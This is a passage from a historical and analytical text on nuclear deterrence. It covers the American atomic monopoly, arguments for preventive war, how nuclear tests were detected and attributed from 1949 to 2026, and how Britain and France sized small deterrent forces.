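In public, Stalin played down the bomb. In September 1946 he told an interviewer that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and could not decide a war. In November 1947 Molotov told an audience at the Bolshoi Theater that the secret of the bomb had long ceased to be a secret, as Time's *Atomic Age to Shake in Our Shoes* reported, though the first Soviet test was still almost two years away.

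Holloway and Pechatnov both think Stalin was deliberately tough in negotiations to make the bomb less useful to the Americans. On 9 December 1945 he recommended a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" to Molotov and other close colleagues. In *Stalin to President Truman* (1945), a message the American government filed under the same date, he said he wanted to cooperate and would talk to Byrnes with full frankness. He could be polite as long as he did not concede anything that looked like a result of pressure.

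Some of this toughness would have occurred without the bomb, because Germany had invaded the Soviet Union with Romanian help in 1941 and Stalin wanted obedient governments on his western border. His cables of 12 and 13 September 1945 are about Romania and Italy, and the passages Pechatnov quotes do not mention the bomb. The evidence that he was also thinking about the bomb comes from his later explanation that the Soviet Union could not accept blackmail and so "gave no grounds for thinking that anything could intimidate us."

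The London meeting was close to an ideal test of whether nuclear threats could force concessions. People doubt most such threats because the target can destroy cities in return, and in 1945 the Soviet Union could not. But Stalin would still have had to believe that Truman would bomb Soviet cities over the membership of the Bulgarian cabinet, a few weeks after the two countries had won a war together. He could also expect that if he gave way once because of the bomb, the Americans would bring it up again.

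Privately, Stalin did not expect the United States to attack without warning, and in 1949 he said it was less ready to attack than the Soviet Union was to repel an attack. But he did expect it to use the bomb if a war broke out for some other reason, so the bomb could make him avoid war without making him give up Romania. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later reached a similar conclusion about nuclear threats in general. They wrote that atomic bombs "have bought precious little coercive leverage for states," which Gavin cites in *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019).

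The Soviet Union had the same difficulty at Berlin, where it had overwhelming local strength but could not make the Western powers abandon their German policy. To stop the airlift, Stalin would have had to order his forces to fire first, and he was no more willing than Truman to start a war over the dispute.

### The argument for preventive war

A few Americans wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it had the bomb. This would have been a preventive war, meant to keep a rival from growing stronger, rather than a preemptive attack on an enemy about to strike.

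Some officers blurred this distinction. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces their arguments to the belief that nothing could stop a bomber attack once it was under way. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, held that an enemy committed an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so destroying that force first would be self-defense. From 1947 he taught at the Air War College as its commandant. Admiral Ralph Ofstie argued for a preventive war with atomic weapons in a classified memo to the Navy.

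In 1947 a board that included Ofstie reported on the previous year's atomic tests at Bikini. Karl Compton, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired it. The board concluded that only offensive measures would generally work as a defense, and that the country had to be ready to take them before an enemy could do significant damage. The Joint Chiefs passed the report to Truman with the paragraphs on this in brackets. They called it a political decision for the president but did not argue against it. Forrestal's covering letter raised the possibility of a law making it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack.

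Truman did not change the policy. He wrote in his memoirs that it was foolish to think war could stop war, since "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, supported a version of the idea between 1945 and 1948. He wanted the United States to threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected the Soviets to give in, but he was prepared for war if they did not. In effect, he was proposing to add the threat that Baruch had left out. He denied for years that he had held this view, but admitted it in 1959.

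Public calls for preventive war became more prominent after the monopoly had ended. American intelligence had expected the Soviet Union to take several more years to build a bomb, so preventive war had seemed less urgent during the monopoly. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a Boston speech that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation ..." Soon afterward Anderson recommended a preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his post. Brodie wrote to Anderson that the episode had put Anderson's view before the country more forcefully than anything else could have.

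The Truman administration had already rejected preventive war that April in NSC-68, a secret review of American policy by a team under Paul Nitze of the State Department (Nitze, 1950, *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*). Like the Harmon committee, the team thought an atomic attack would neither make the Soviet Union surrender nor stop its armies from taking most of Europe and Asia. It warned that Soviet forces might then be able to prevent another landing like Normandy. It also expected many Americans and even more Europeans to find a surprise attack repugnant, and doubted that military victory would settle the contest between the two political systems.

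Nitze's team instead recommended a large buildup of conventional and nuclear forces. It expected the Soviet Union to have enough bombs by 1954 to devastate Britain and seriously damage the United States. According to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, American officials in these years saw their nuclear lead as a "wasting asset," which would lose its value as the Soviet arsenal grew. He argues that this made them cautious at first, because they wanted to avoid a general war until they had rearmed. By 1953 the buildup had given them a great advantage, and they were more willing to risk a wider war. That September Eisenhower asked his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most favorable moment. In January 1955 he approved a policy paper that ruled out preventive war.

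The practical objection to preventive war was strongest during the monopoly, when the United States did not have enough bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. By the time it had enough, the Soviet Union had bombs of its own.

### What the monopoly did achieve

Avey argues that the monopoly restrained the Soviet Union without making it obedient. Stalin avoided a direct confrontation until 1948, then kept his aims limited. The Soviet Union accepted a political defeat over Berlin even though it could have overrun most of Europe. Avey cites Stalin's remark after the first Soviet test that if the bomb had come a year or a year and a half later, the Soviets might have had it "tested" on themselves.

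Avey's argument is plausible, but he acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered the risk of an American atomic attack when they made their decisions about Berlin. He relies on their general fear of the bomb and on how well their behavior fits it. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war, including the damage from the last one and an American economy nearly three times the size of his own. He also blockaded Berlin about a year before his first bomb test, although waiting would have been safer. Avey's explanation is that Stalin could not wait because West Germany was being created, which means that the monopoly did not deter him when he thought a vital interest was at stake.

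The monopoly may have had its largest effect on the United States. Holloway argues that it made American leaders more confident about promising to defend other countries, above all in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. The United States had about two divisions in Germany and was not willing to pay for an army that could match the Soviet one, but the bomb allowed it to make the commitment anyway. Truman and his advisers only had to make Stalin doubt that an invasion would be worthwhile, not force anyone to give something up.

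Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin both more careful about using force and less willing to compromise. If so, it made the United States more secure but also made negotiations harder, and the Cold War became tenser than it would have been without the bomb.

### One case and one president

There has been only one nuclear monopoly, and Truman was president for all of it. Eisenhower regarded the bomb as much closer to an ordinary weapon than Truman did. In February 1953 he told the National Security Council that it should consider using tactical atomic weapons in Korea, and in March he said that the taboo on using them had to be destroyed. These remarks are weak evidence of what he would have done in Truman's place, since the Soviet Union had atomic bombs by 1953 and Eisenhower did not use the weapon either.

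Other parts of the explanation depend less on Truman. Any president would have had to worry about the Red Army taking Western Europe, and would have found it hard to convince Stalin that the United States would destroy Soviet cities over a Balkan government. These reasons would apply to other monopolists whose rivals could hurt them in some other way, or who wanted to take something the rival already held. They would apply much less if the rival had no way to retaliate.

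Bombs and long-range aircraft were scarce only in the first years of the technology. A country with the American arsenal of 1953, facing a rival that had no bombs and could not overrun its allies, would have been in a much stronger position than Truman was. No country has had that advantage over another great power.

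## How nuclear weapons become known: tests, detection and attribution

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly on 29 August 1949, when it secretly exploded a plutonium bomb at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Truman announced the explosion 25 days later. This probably stunned the Soviet leaders, who did not know the United States could detect a distant test.

Keeping the bomb's existence secret seems to defeat the purpose of having it, because retaliation deters only an opponent who expects it. The opponent must also expect its victim to know who attacked. If a state could destroy a city without being identified, even a large and well-hidden arsenal would not deter it.

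### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project to build the American bomb, gave three forecasts in late 1945 of how long other countries would need to build one. In September he thought the Soviet Union would need 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another great power would need 5 to 20 years, and in November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 if they worked in complete secrecy. In 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated 5 years, which meant about 1951.

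The historian Michael Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the people with the most access to secrets tended to make the worst forecasts of when the Soviets would get the bomb. Groves knew that a trust he controlled had cornered 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought little of Soviet industry. He was right about what would slow the Soviets down, but he did not allow for Stalin, who could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population and strip factories from Eastern Europe. Uranium also turned out to be reasonably plentiful once people looked for it. Spies inside the Manhattan Project saved the Soviets another year or two, according to William Burr (2009).

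In July 1948 the CIA told Truman that the Soviets might conceivably test a bomb by mid-1950 but would most probably do so in mid-1953. American agencies repeated the estimate in July 1949, six weeks before the first Soviet test. A CIA office repeated it again on 20 September, three weeks after the test, when other officials already had evidence of it. That office had overlooked reports from the CIA's own agents about a plant in the Soviet zone of Germany that made pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium metal. The agency's director later told Congress that the error was only "a few months." That was roughly true of the earliest date, but the most probable date was nearly four years too late.

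### Alert 112

The Americans detected the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949 because they had started preparing two years earlier. In September 1947 Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, gave the Army Air Forces the job of detecting foreign atomic activity. An atomic explosion in the open air leaves radioactive particles that winds can carry for thousands of miles, and by the spring of 1949 weather planes were routinely flying over the North Pacific with filters to catch them.

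On 3 September 1949 one of these planes, a converted B-29, flew from Misawa in Japan to Alaska and returned with radioactive filters. The detection system had raised 111 earlier alerts, all from natural causes such as earthquakes. Six days after the flight, according to Foreign Policy, the CIA's director told Truman of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific. The Americans sent up more planes and told the British that the air mass would pass north of Scotland, where British planes collected more debris. The U.S. Navy found traces in rainwater it had been secretly collecting in Alaska and Washington, D.C.

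Chemists could date the debris because fission products decay at different known rates. Barium-140 has a half-life of 12.8 days and cerium-144 has one of 285 days. If R₀ is the ratio of the first to the second just after an explosion and R is the ratio in the sample, the age is t = ln(R₀/R)/(λ₁ − λ₂), where each λ is 0.693 divided by the half-life. If the ratio has fallen to 60 percent of R₀, the sample is about ten days old. Different pairs of fission products in bomb debris give roughly the same date because the explosion made all the atoms at once. A reactor makes them over months, so material leaking from one would give conflicting dates.

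The private company Tracerlab and the Los Alamos laboratory analyzed samples separately, while Weather Bureau analysts traced the winds backward. The Air Force concluded that the Soviets had exploded a plutonium bomb between 27 and 30 August, and an expert panel that included Oppenheimer agreed. On 23 September, Truman announced evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union "within recent weeks" (*Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*, 1949), without giving a date or explaining how he knew. According to the History News Network, he wanted to speak before the Soviets could boast.

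Air sampling depended on some luck with the weather and on looking at the right time. Britain might have missed important evidence without the American warning, because its next routine sampling flight was not due until 14 September. The method also works poorly on underground tests, which trap most of the debris.

### Why Moscow kept silent

Soviet officials hinted at a bomb before they had one. In 1947 Molotov claimed that the secret of the bomb no longer existed, and in 1948 his deputy, Andrei Vyshinsky, told the United Nations that the American monopoly was an illusion. Gordin thinks the hints were meant to discourage an American attack. Once the Soviets had tested a bomb, they said nothing, because the news might have provoked an attack before they could build a stockpile, and they did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own program. Even after Truman announced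 the test, they did not admit to it, and instead tried to give the impression that they had had the bomb since 1947.

While a new nuclear state has only a few weapons in places an enemy might find, publicity can invite an attack or a larger enemy buildup. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either country had a weapon. Once a state has scattered and hidden enough weapons for some to survive an attack, it benefits from its enemies knowing about them. The period in between is difficult because the evidence that would best convince an enemy, such as the number and location of the weapons, would also help it plan a first strike.

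The Soviet leaders feared that their test would provoke an American attack or a military buildup. The Truman administration rejected preventive war, but the test helped bring about NSC-68, which called for much higher military spending. In January 1950 Truman also ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue.

The discovery of the Soviet bomb unexpectedly benefited the Soviets, because the Americans overestimated their arsenal. In October 1949 Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviets could already drop atomic bombs on the northwestern United States and fly home, using the Tu-4, a copy of the B-29. But they had only a handful of deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. Waltz later expected small nuclear states to benefit from similar uncertainty among their enemies. Burr argues that the bomb also emboldened Stalin to approve North Korea's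 invasion of the South in 1950, although the Communist victory in China had given him another reason for confidence.

### Israel's undeclared weapons

Israel built a reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, with French help, and most historians think it had its first crude bombs by the war of June 1967. It has never acknowledged them. The historian Avner Cohen traces the arrangement behind this silence to a private meeting in September 1969 between President Nixon and Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister. Israel would not test or declare its weapons, and the United States would stop pressing it to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most countries promise not to build nuclear weapons.

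Scholars call this policy opacity. It can deter because Israel's enemies learn about the arsenal in other ways. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Dimona, gave the *Sunday Times* photographs from inside the plant, and outside analysts now commonly estimate that Israel has about 90 warheads. A declaration would add little to that knowledge, but it would embarrass the United States, which opposes the spread of nuclear weapons, and put more pressure on Arab governments to build their own.

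It is unclear how much Israel's undeclared arsenal has deterred its enemies. Egypt and Syria attacked in October 1973, when they had reason to suspect that Israel had the bomb. They sought to recover land that Israel had taken in 1967, which fits the idea that the bomb limited their aims. But Egypt also had a conventional reason to stop early, because its army was safe from Israeli planes only near its own antiaircraft missiles. Iraq fired conventionally armed missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, as did Iran in 2024. Declaring the weapons might not have prevented these missile attacks, since few people would expect Israel to destroy a city in reply.

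A state can build some types of nuclear bomb without testing them. The Hiroshima bomb fired one piece of uranium into another, a design so simple that the United States used it in war without a full test. South Africa built six bombs of this type and revealed them in 1993, after dismantling them. A plutonium bomb has to squeeze its core evenly from all sides, so its owner and its enemies have more reason to doubt that an untested one would work.

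### The flash of September 1979

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite recorded a double flash of light over the ocean south of Africa. The United States had launched the Vela satellites to watch for violations of the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A nuclear fireball in the air brightens, dims for a fraction of a second while its shock wave hides the hotter gas inside, and brightens again as the shock wave cools and becomes transparent. Few natural events produce that pattern, and every earlier double flash that the satellites had recorded and analysts could check had come from a nuclear explosion.

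President Carter's science adviser appointed a panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel concluded in 1980 that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion. Readings from the satellite's two light sensors differed more than they should have for a distant event, and the panel suggested that sunlight had reflected off debris after a small meteoroid hit the satellite. American planes had searched for fallout and found none.

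Other government scientists disagreed, including a team at the Naval Research Laboratory that studied underwater sound recordings. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright reexamined those recordings and reports of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, and argued that both pointed to a small nuclear test. Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. The evidence for a test is now stronger than the Ruina panel's report suggests, but nobody has proved who carried it out, though Israel and South Africa remain the main suspects.

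If the 1979 Vela flash was a nuclear test, the state responsible learned whether its device worked and faced almost no diplomatic consequences. Carter, who had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt, had good reasons not to pursue the matter.

### Testing in the open

India exploded a nuclear device underground in 1974 and called the test peaceful. In 1995 American satellites spotted preparations for another test, and American diplomats persuaded India to cancel it by showing Indian officials the photographs. The Indians learned from the photographs what the satellites could see. In 1998 they worked largely at night and put equipment back in its usual place by morning, and the tests of 11 and 13 May surprised the CIA. Pakistan tested later that month.

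India and Pakistan had each long wanted the other to suspect that it could build a bomb. A. Q. Khan, Pakistan's best-known nuclear scientist, hinted as much in a newspaper interview in 1987, during a military crisis with India. The 1998 tests replaced suspicion with certainty and brought American sanctions, but neither government could dictate what others believed about its weapons. India announced that one device was a hydrogen bomb of about 43 kilotons, while many foreign seismologists estimated the combined yield of all three explosions that day at less than half of that.

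In October 2006, North Korea announced its first nuclear test six days in advance and told China to expect a yield of about four kilotons. The actual yield was less than one. A public failure can make an arsenal look weaker than secrecy would have, but North Korea kept testing, and its sixth test, in 2017, exceeded 100 kilotons. The worldwide monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) recorded all six tests, according to *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026).

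Seismometers can measure the size of an underground explosion but cannot identify its fuel. After North Korea's 2009 test, no station detected radioactive gas. After the 2013 test, radioactive xenon took 55 days to reach a station in Japan, and by then it had decayed too far to show whether the bomb had used plutonium or uranium.

### Finding out who attacked

A missile is the easiest weapon to trace. Infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust soon after launch, and radars then track its path, which operators can use to calculate the launch point. If a submarine fired the missile, the launch point is only a patch of ocean, though few navies could have fired it. Satellites can also raise false alarms. In September 1983 a Soviet system mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction.

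A bomb delivered by truck or ship leaves no flight path to trace, so investigators would have to start with its debris. Nuclear forensics uses the same chemistry that identified the 1949 Soviet test. For example, the share of plutonium-240 in a bomb's plutonium rises with the time the fuel spent in a reactor. Fallout from China's first test, in 1964, contained uranium-235, which surprised American analysts who had expected plutonium.

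Investigators can compare debris only with material they have samples of, or whose composition they can predict from what they know of a country's reactors. Even a perfect match would identify only the producer of the material, which could have been stolen. The work could take days or weeks, and a president would be under pressure to respond at once.

Lieber and Press argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013) that attribution would rarely depend on the debris alone. They examined a decade of terrorism and found that investigators had identified the group responsible for 97 percent of attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally. Few countries sponsor terrorism, and few groups have more than one sponsor. Of the sponsors, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough fissile material to make them. A government that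 gave terrorists a bomb would therefore be one of very few suspects.

These attacks were conventional, and terrorists often want credit for killing many people. The anthrax letters of 2001 are less reassuring, because the attacker used a rare material and claimed no cause that led back to him. The FBI took nearly seven years to name a suspect, an Army scientist who had just killed himself, and a National Academies committee later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the spores came from. Early judgments can also be wrong. After Islamists bombed trains in Madrid in 2004, the Spanish government first blamed Basque separatists.

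These cases weaken the claim that a victim would quickly identify the culprit with certainty. They weaken the argument about deterrence less, because a state that sponsored an attack would still have to be confident that nobody would trace the bomb to it, and would risk its own destruction if it were wrong. But that argument does not cover theft, because a government whose bomb was stolen did not choose to take the risk.

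### The testing moratorium

The Soviet Union last announced a nuclear test in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have announced any since. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear explosions, but it has not entered into force. The United States, China and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, as the Romanian broadcaster Digi24 noted. The remaining limits are national promises, which do not all mean the same thing. The United States rules out any self-sustaining chain reaction, while Russia and China have not said what they count as a test.

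On 30 October 2025 President Trump wrote that he had ordered tests of American nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because of other countries' testing programs. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said three days later that the plans did not involve nuclear explosions, according to the BBC's *Trump's planned tests are 'not nuclear explosions', US energy secretary says*. A White House official later said that nothing had been ruled out.

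Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, explained the president's order in the *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, delivered in Geneva the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired. He said the president had been referring to secret Russian and Chinese tests. He accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and of preparing others with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. China denies the accusations.

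The public evidence that China conducted a test is thin. The monitoring network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tons or more. Floyd said on 17 February that the network had recorded two far smaller events, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test, but that the data could not show what caused them. Their estimated locations were well over 100 kilometers from China's test site at Lop Nur, according to *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), from the Japanese research institute JIIA. Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said the signal was almost certainly an explosion, with a yield of about ten tons if the Chinese had done nothing to muffle it.

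DiNanno said that China muffled its tests by decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. In a 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt dome, American scientists weakened the seismic signal roughly 70-fold this way. At that ratio, a decoupled explosion of 700 tons would produce about the same seismic signal as an ordinary underground explosion of 10 tons. The small signal therefore can neither confirm nor disprove the accusation, and the United States has not published its other evidence.

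Equal testing could mean very different things depending on which alleged tests the United States wants to match. A Hoover Institution review of the moratorium puts the small Russian experiments at up to perhaps two kilograms of TNT equivalent, far below the alleged Chinese test. It cites a 2012 National Research Council finding that tests of 1 to 100 tons could help a country check its computer models and develop low-yield weapons, but that new kinds of strategic weapons would probably require several much larger explosions. Concealed tests of 1 to 100 tons would give nobody reason to doubt that China can retaliate. Open testing would probably help China more than the United States, which has carried out 1,030 tests to China's 45. Vladimir Putin has said Russia would respond in kind to an American test, and Floyd warned the newspaper Kommersant of a domino effect.

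The United States has not announced a nuclear explosion since Trump's order. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials were talking quietly with China about its arsenal and suspected tests, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). American and Chinese officials were also discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (2026). Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks in November but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to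 The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

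## How small a force was enough: Britain, France and China

Once an opponent knows that a country has nuclear weapons, deterrence depends on how much damage the country could still do after being attacked. In the 1960s American officials tried to work out how much damage was enough. Britain, France and China could not afford forces that met the American standard, so they settled for forces that could do much less damage.

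### How much damage deters

In December 1964 Robert McNamara told President Lyndon Johnson that American forces had to be capable of what he called assured destruction. His memorandum, *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation*, suggested that killing 25 percent of the Soviet population, or 55 million people at the time, and wrecking more than two-thirds of Soviet industry would destroy the Soviet Union "as a national society" and so deter it. *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*, a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, reproduces his estimates of what one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities with few fallout shelters.

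| Warheads delivered | Soviet deaths (millions) | Share of population killed | Share of industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% |

Industrial damage levels off at about 400 warheads, and the next 400 destroy only another 3 percent of industry. Deaths keep rising, but they fall from about 250,000 per warhead for the first 100 to about 30,000 per warhead for the last 800, because the attacker hits the biggest cities first. After about 850 warheads, it is bombing towns of fewer than 20,000 people. McNamara concluded that once the United States had the ability to assure destruction, anyone who wanted more offensive weapons had to show that those weapons would limit damage to the United States.

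This was a good argument against building without limit, but the bend in the curve only shows where extra warheads stop adding much damage, not how much damage frightens a government. The numbers were also rough. A later Pentagon estimate, summarized in a State Department *Editorial Note*, had 100 warheads killing 37 million people, about 50 percent more than in McNamara's table. By then officials had lowered the standard to destroying 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. Two of McNamara's former aides, Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, described the standard as a "judgment" that he had reached and others had accepted.

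The standard did not determine the size of the American force either. In a 1967 speech quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara said that the United States had more than 2,200 weapons on alert alone, and that 400 of them would be enough to kill over a third of the Soviet population. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that McNamara had settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the center of the force, as a number Congress would find "acceptably large" when the Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000 (reproduced on the blog Arms Control Wonk, 2011).

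### Counting in equivalent megatons

McNamara's table assumes warheads of one megaton, but most British, French and modern American warheads are much smaller. To compare them, planners use equivalent megatons. The area that a blast destroys grows with the yield to the power two-thirds, so for N warheads that each yield Y megatons,

equivalent megatons = N × Y^(2/3).

A 100-kiloton warhead has a yield of 0.1 megatons, which is about 0.215 equivalent megatons (0.1^(2/3)). A hundred of them total about 21.5 equivalent megatons, although their combined yield is only 10 megatons. A single 10-megaton bomb provides about 4.6, because it wastes much of its energy on ground it has already destroyed. To reach 400 equivalent megatons with 100-kiloton warheads, a country would have to deliver about 1,860 of them.

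The measure leaves out fire and fallout, and it overstates the damage from a very large bomb on a small city, where much of the blast falls on fields. But it is accurate enough to show how far the smaller nuclear powers were from McNamara's standard. The first French force had about 36 bombers on duty with one 60-kiloton bomb each, or 5.5 equivalent megatons if every bomber had reached its target. A British submarine of the 1970s carried 48 warheads of about 200 kilotons each, or 16 equivalent megatons.

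McNamara may have overestimated how many warheads his standard required. In 2001 NRDC simulated two attacks on Russian cities. One used 192 warheads of 475 kilotons from a single American submarine, and the other used 150 land-based missiles with one 300-kiloton warhead each. NRDC assumed that 80 percent of the weapons would work, which leaves about 94 equivalent megatons in the first attack and 54 in the second. Both attacks exceeded McNamara's goals, partly because Russia had only 152 million people, while his table implies a Soviet population of about 240 million.

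Bundy thought the real standard was far lower. In a 1969 article he contrasted what political leaders think with the calculations of strategists who called tens of millions of deaths acceptable. Forsyth (2012), in *The Common Sense of Small Nuclear Arsenals*, quotes Bundy's conclusion that any leader would recognize in advance that a decision costing his country even one city to a hydrogen bomb was "a catastrophic blunder," and that losing ten cities would be a disaster beyond history. Forsyth gives the example of a 300-kiloton warhead above Trafalgar Square on a workday, which would kill about 240,000 people at once.

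Boyd (2016), in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, uses American behavior to estimate how much damage would deter the United States. The country has spent heavily on missile defenses and on radiation detectors at ports, and it invaded Iraq partly out of fear of a single bomb. Boyd infers that a state able to explode one weapon in an American city may be able to deter the United States. The inference is too strong, since nobody gains by tolerating nuclear terrorists, whereas a president at war might accept some risk to protect something vital. Boyd considers this objection but doubts that leaders can hold two such different attitudes at once. The Soviet Union of the 1940s is a harder case for his argument, because its leaders had just come through the German invasion. The damage needed to deter an attacker probably depends on what the attacker hopes to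 gain, and French strategists based their doctrine on this idea.

### Britain and the Moscow criterion

Britain at first relied on bombers, which a Soviet surprise attack might have caught on their runways. In December 1962 Kennedy agreed to sell it Polaris, a missile that submarines fire from underwater. Britain built four submarines with 16 missiles each and has kept at least one on patrol since 1969. The Soviet Union could destroy any submarines in port but did not know where to find those at sea.

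Britain already had an American promise of protection through NATO, but British governments argued that their own nuclear force gave the alliance a second center of decision. A Soviet leader who doubted that an American president would risk New York for Europe would still have to consider whether a British prime minister might act alone.

One submarine could not destroy a quarter of the Soviet population, so British planners required only that it be able to destroy Moscow, a standard that became known as the Moscow criterion. Moscow was the largest Soviet city and housed the government, the high command and the Communist Party leadership. Planners thought that Soviet leaders who had survived enormous losses in the Second World War might still fear losing control of the country.

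The Soviet Union then put 64 interceptors around Moscow, the only Soviet city with such a defense. A Polaris submarine could launch at most 48 warheads, three on each missile. The three fell close together on the same target, so one nuclear-armed interceptor might destroy several at once. Britain could have aimed at Leningrad and other undefended cities or bought a newer American missile, but it chose to modify Polaris in a secret program called Chevaline. The new front end carried two hardened warheads and a maneuvering platform that scattered decoys to give the defenders too many objects to shoot at. Chevaline entered service in 1982.

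Chevaline cost about £1 billion, several times the original estimate, and Parliament did not hear of it until January 1980. It also left each submarine with 32 warheads instead of 48 and shortened the missile's range, which gave the submarines less ocean to hide in. The Americans could overwhelm the same 64 interceptors by sending more of the warheads they already had. Condition 1, that defenses cannot stop enough weapons, is therefore harder for a small power to meet than for a large one, even against a modest defense.

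British ministers disagreed about whether deterrence required the ability to destroy Moscow. In 1978 officials studying a replacement for Polaris set out several levels of damage that they thought would deter the Soviet Union. One was the destruction of the Soviet government's centers in and around Moscow, and another was crippling damage to about ten other large cities. David Owen, the foreign secretary, thought the officials were asking for too much and that the threat of killing about a million Soviet people would be enough. The question became less urgent after Margaret Thatcher's government bought the American Trident missile, which could meet the more demanding standards.

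### France and the value of the stake

When Kennedy visited Paris in 1961, Charles de Gaulle asked him whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. De Gaulle did not believe it would, and he did not think any country could leave its survival to another's promise. France had tested its first nuclear bomb the year before.

Pierre Gallois, a retired air force general who worked for the company that built France's nuclear bomber, supplied the theory. The French call it deterrence of the strong by the weak. Conquering France would be worth much less to the Soviet Union than defeating the United States, so France needed to threaten much less damage. Gallois called this proportional deterrence. An attack is a bad bargain when

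p × D > V,

where p is the chance, in the attacker's judgment, that France would retaliate, D is the damage France could do, and V is what France is worth to the attacker.

Suppose Soviet leaders would have given up two large cities to control France, and the French force could destroy ten. Attacking would not have been worth it if the Soviets thought the chance of retaliation was above 20 percent. If they would have given up ten cities to be rid of the United States, the Americans would have had to threaten 50 to deter them at the same chance of retaliation. De Gaulle reportedly said that nobody lightly attacks people who can kill 80 million Russians, even if the attacker could kill 800 million Frenchmen, supposing there were that many.

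In a speech at Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 1962, McNamara called small independent nuclear forces dangerous, expensive, likely to become obsolete and not credible as deterrents. The French sociologist Raymond Aron raised a related objection about p. France could hurt the Soviet Union badly, but the Soviet Union could wipe out France, so a French president who retaliated would be choosing his country's destruction. If Soviet leaders were certain that he would not retaliate, p would be zero and the size of D would not matter.

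Aron's objection applies to every nuclear threat between countries that can destroy each other, but it applies less to France's threat than to the American promise to defend France. A French president would be deciding after an attack on France itself, when he might have little left to protect, and Soviet leaders could hardly be certain what he would do. The doctrine was weakest against threats short of an attack on France. If Soviet troops were advancing through West Germany, p might be very small until they reached the French border. In the 1970s France added short-range nuclear missiles, which it planned to use as a final warning before attacking Soviet cities.

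France's nuclear forces took about a decade to become hard to destroy. The Mirage IV bomber went on alert in 1964, but it flew from known airfields and needed to refuel from American-built tanker planes to reach the Soviet Union. In 1971 France put the first of 18 missiles in silos on the Albion plateau in the south. The Soviet Union could have destroyed the silos with a few dozen warheads, but French strategists saw some value in forcing an enemy to begin with an unmistakable nuclear attack on French soil. Submarines began patrolling in 1972 and gave France a force that the Soviets could not easily find. France dismantled the silos in the late 1990s and kept the submarines and aircraft.

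The Soviet Union never attacked Britain or France, but this is weak evidence that their small nuclear forces were enough to deter an attack. Attacking either would probably have meant war with the United States, which had troops in West Germany. China had no such protection after it broke with the Soviet Union around 1960.

### China's twenty missiles

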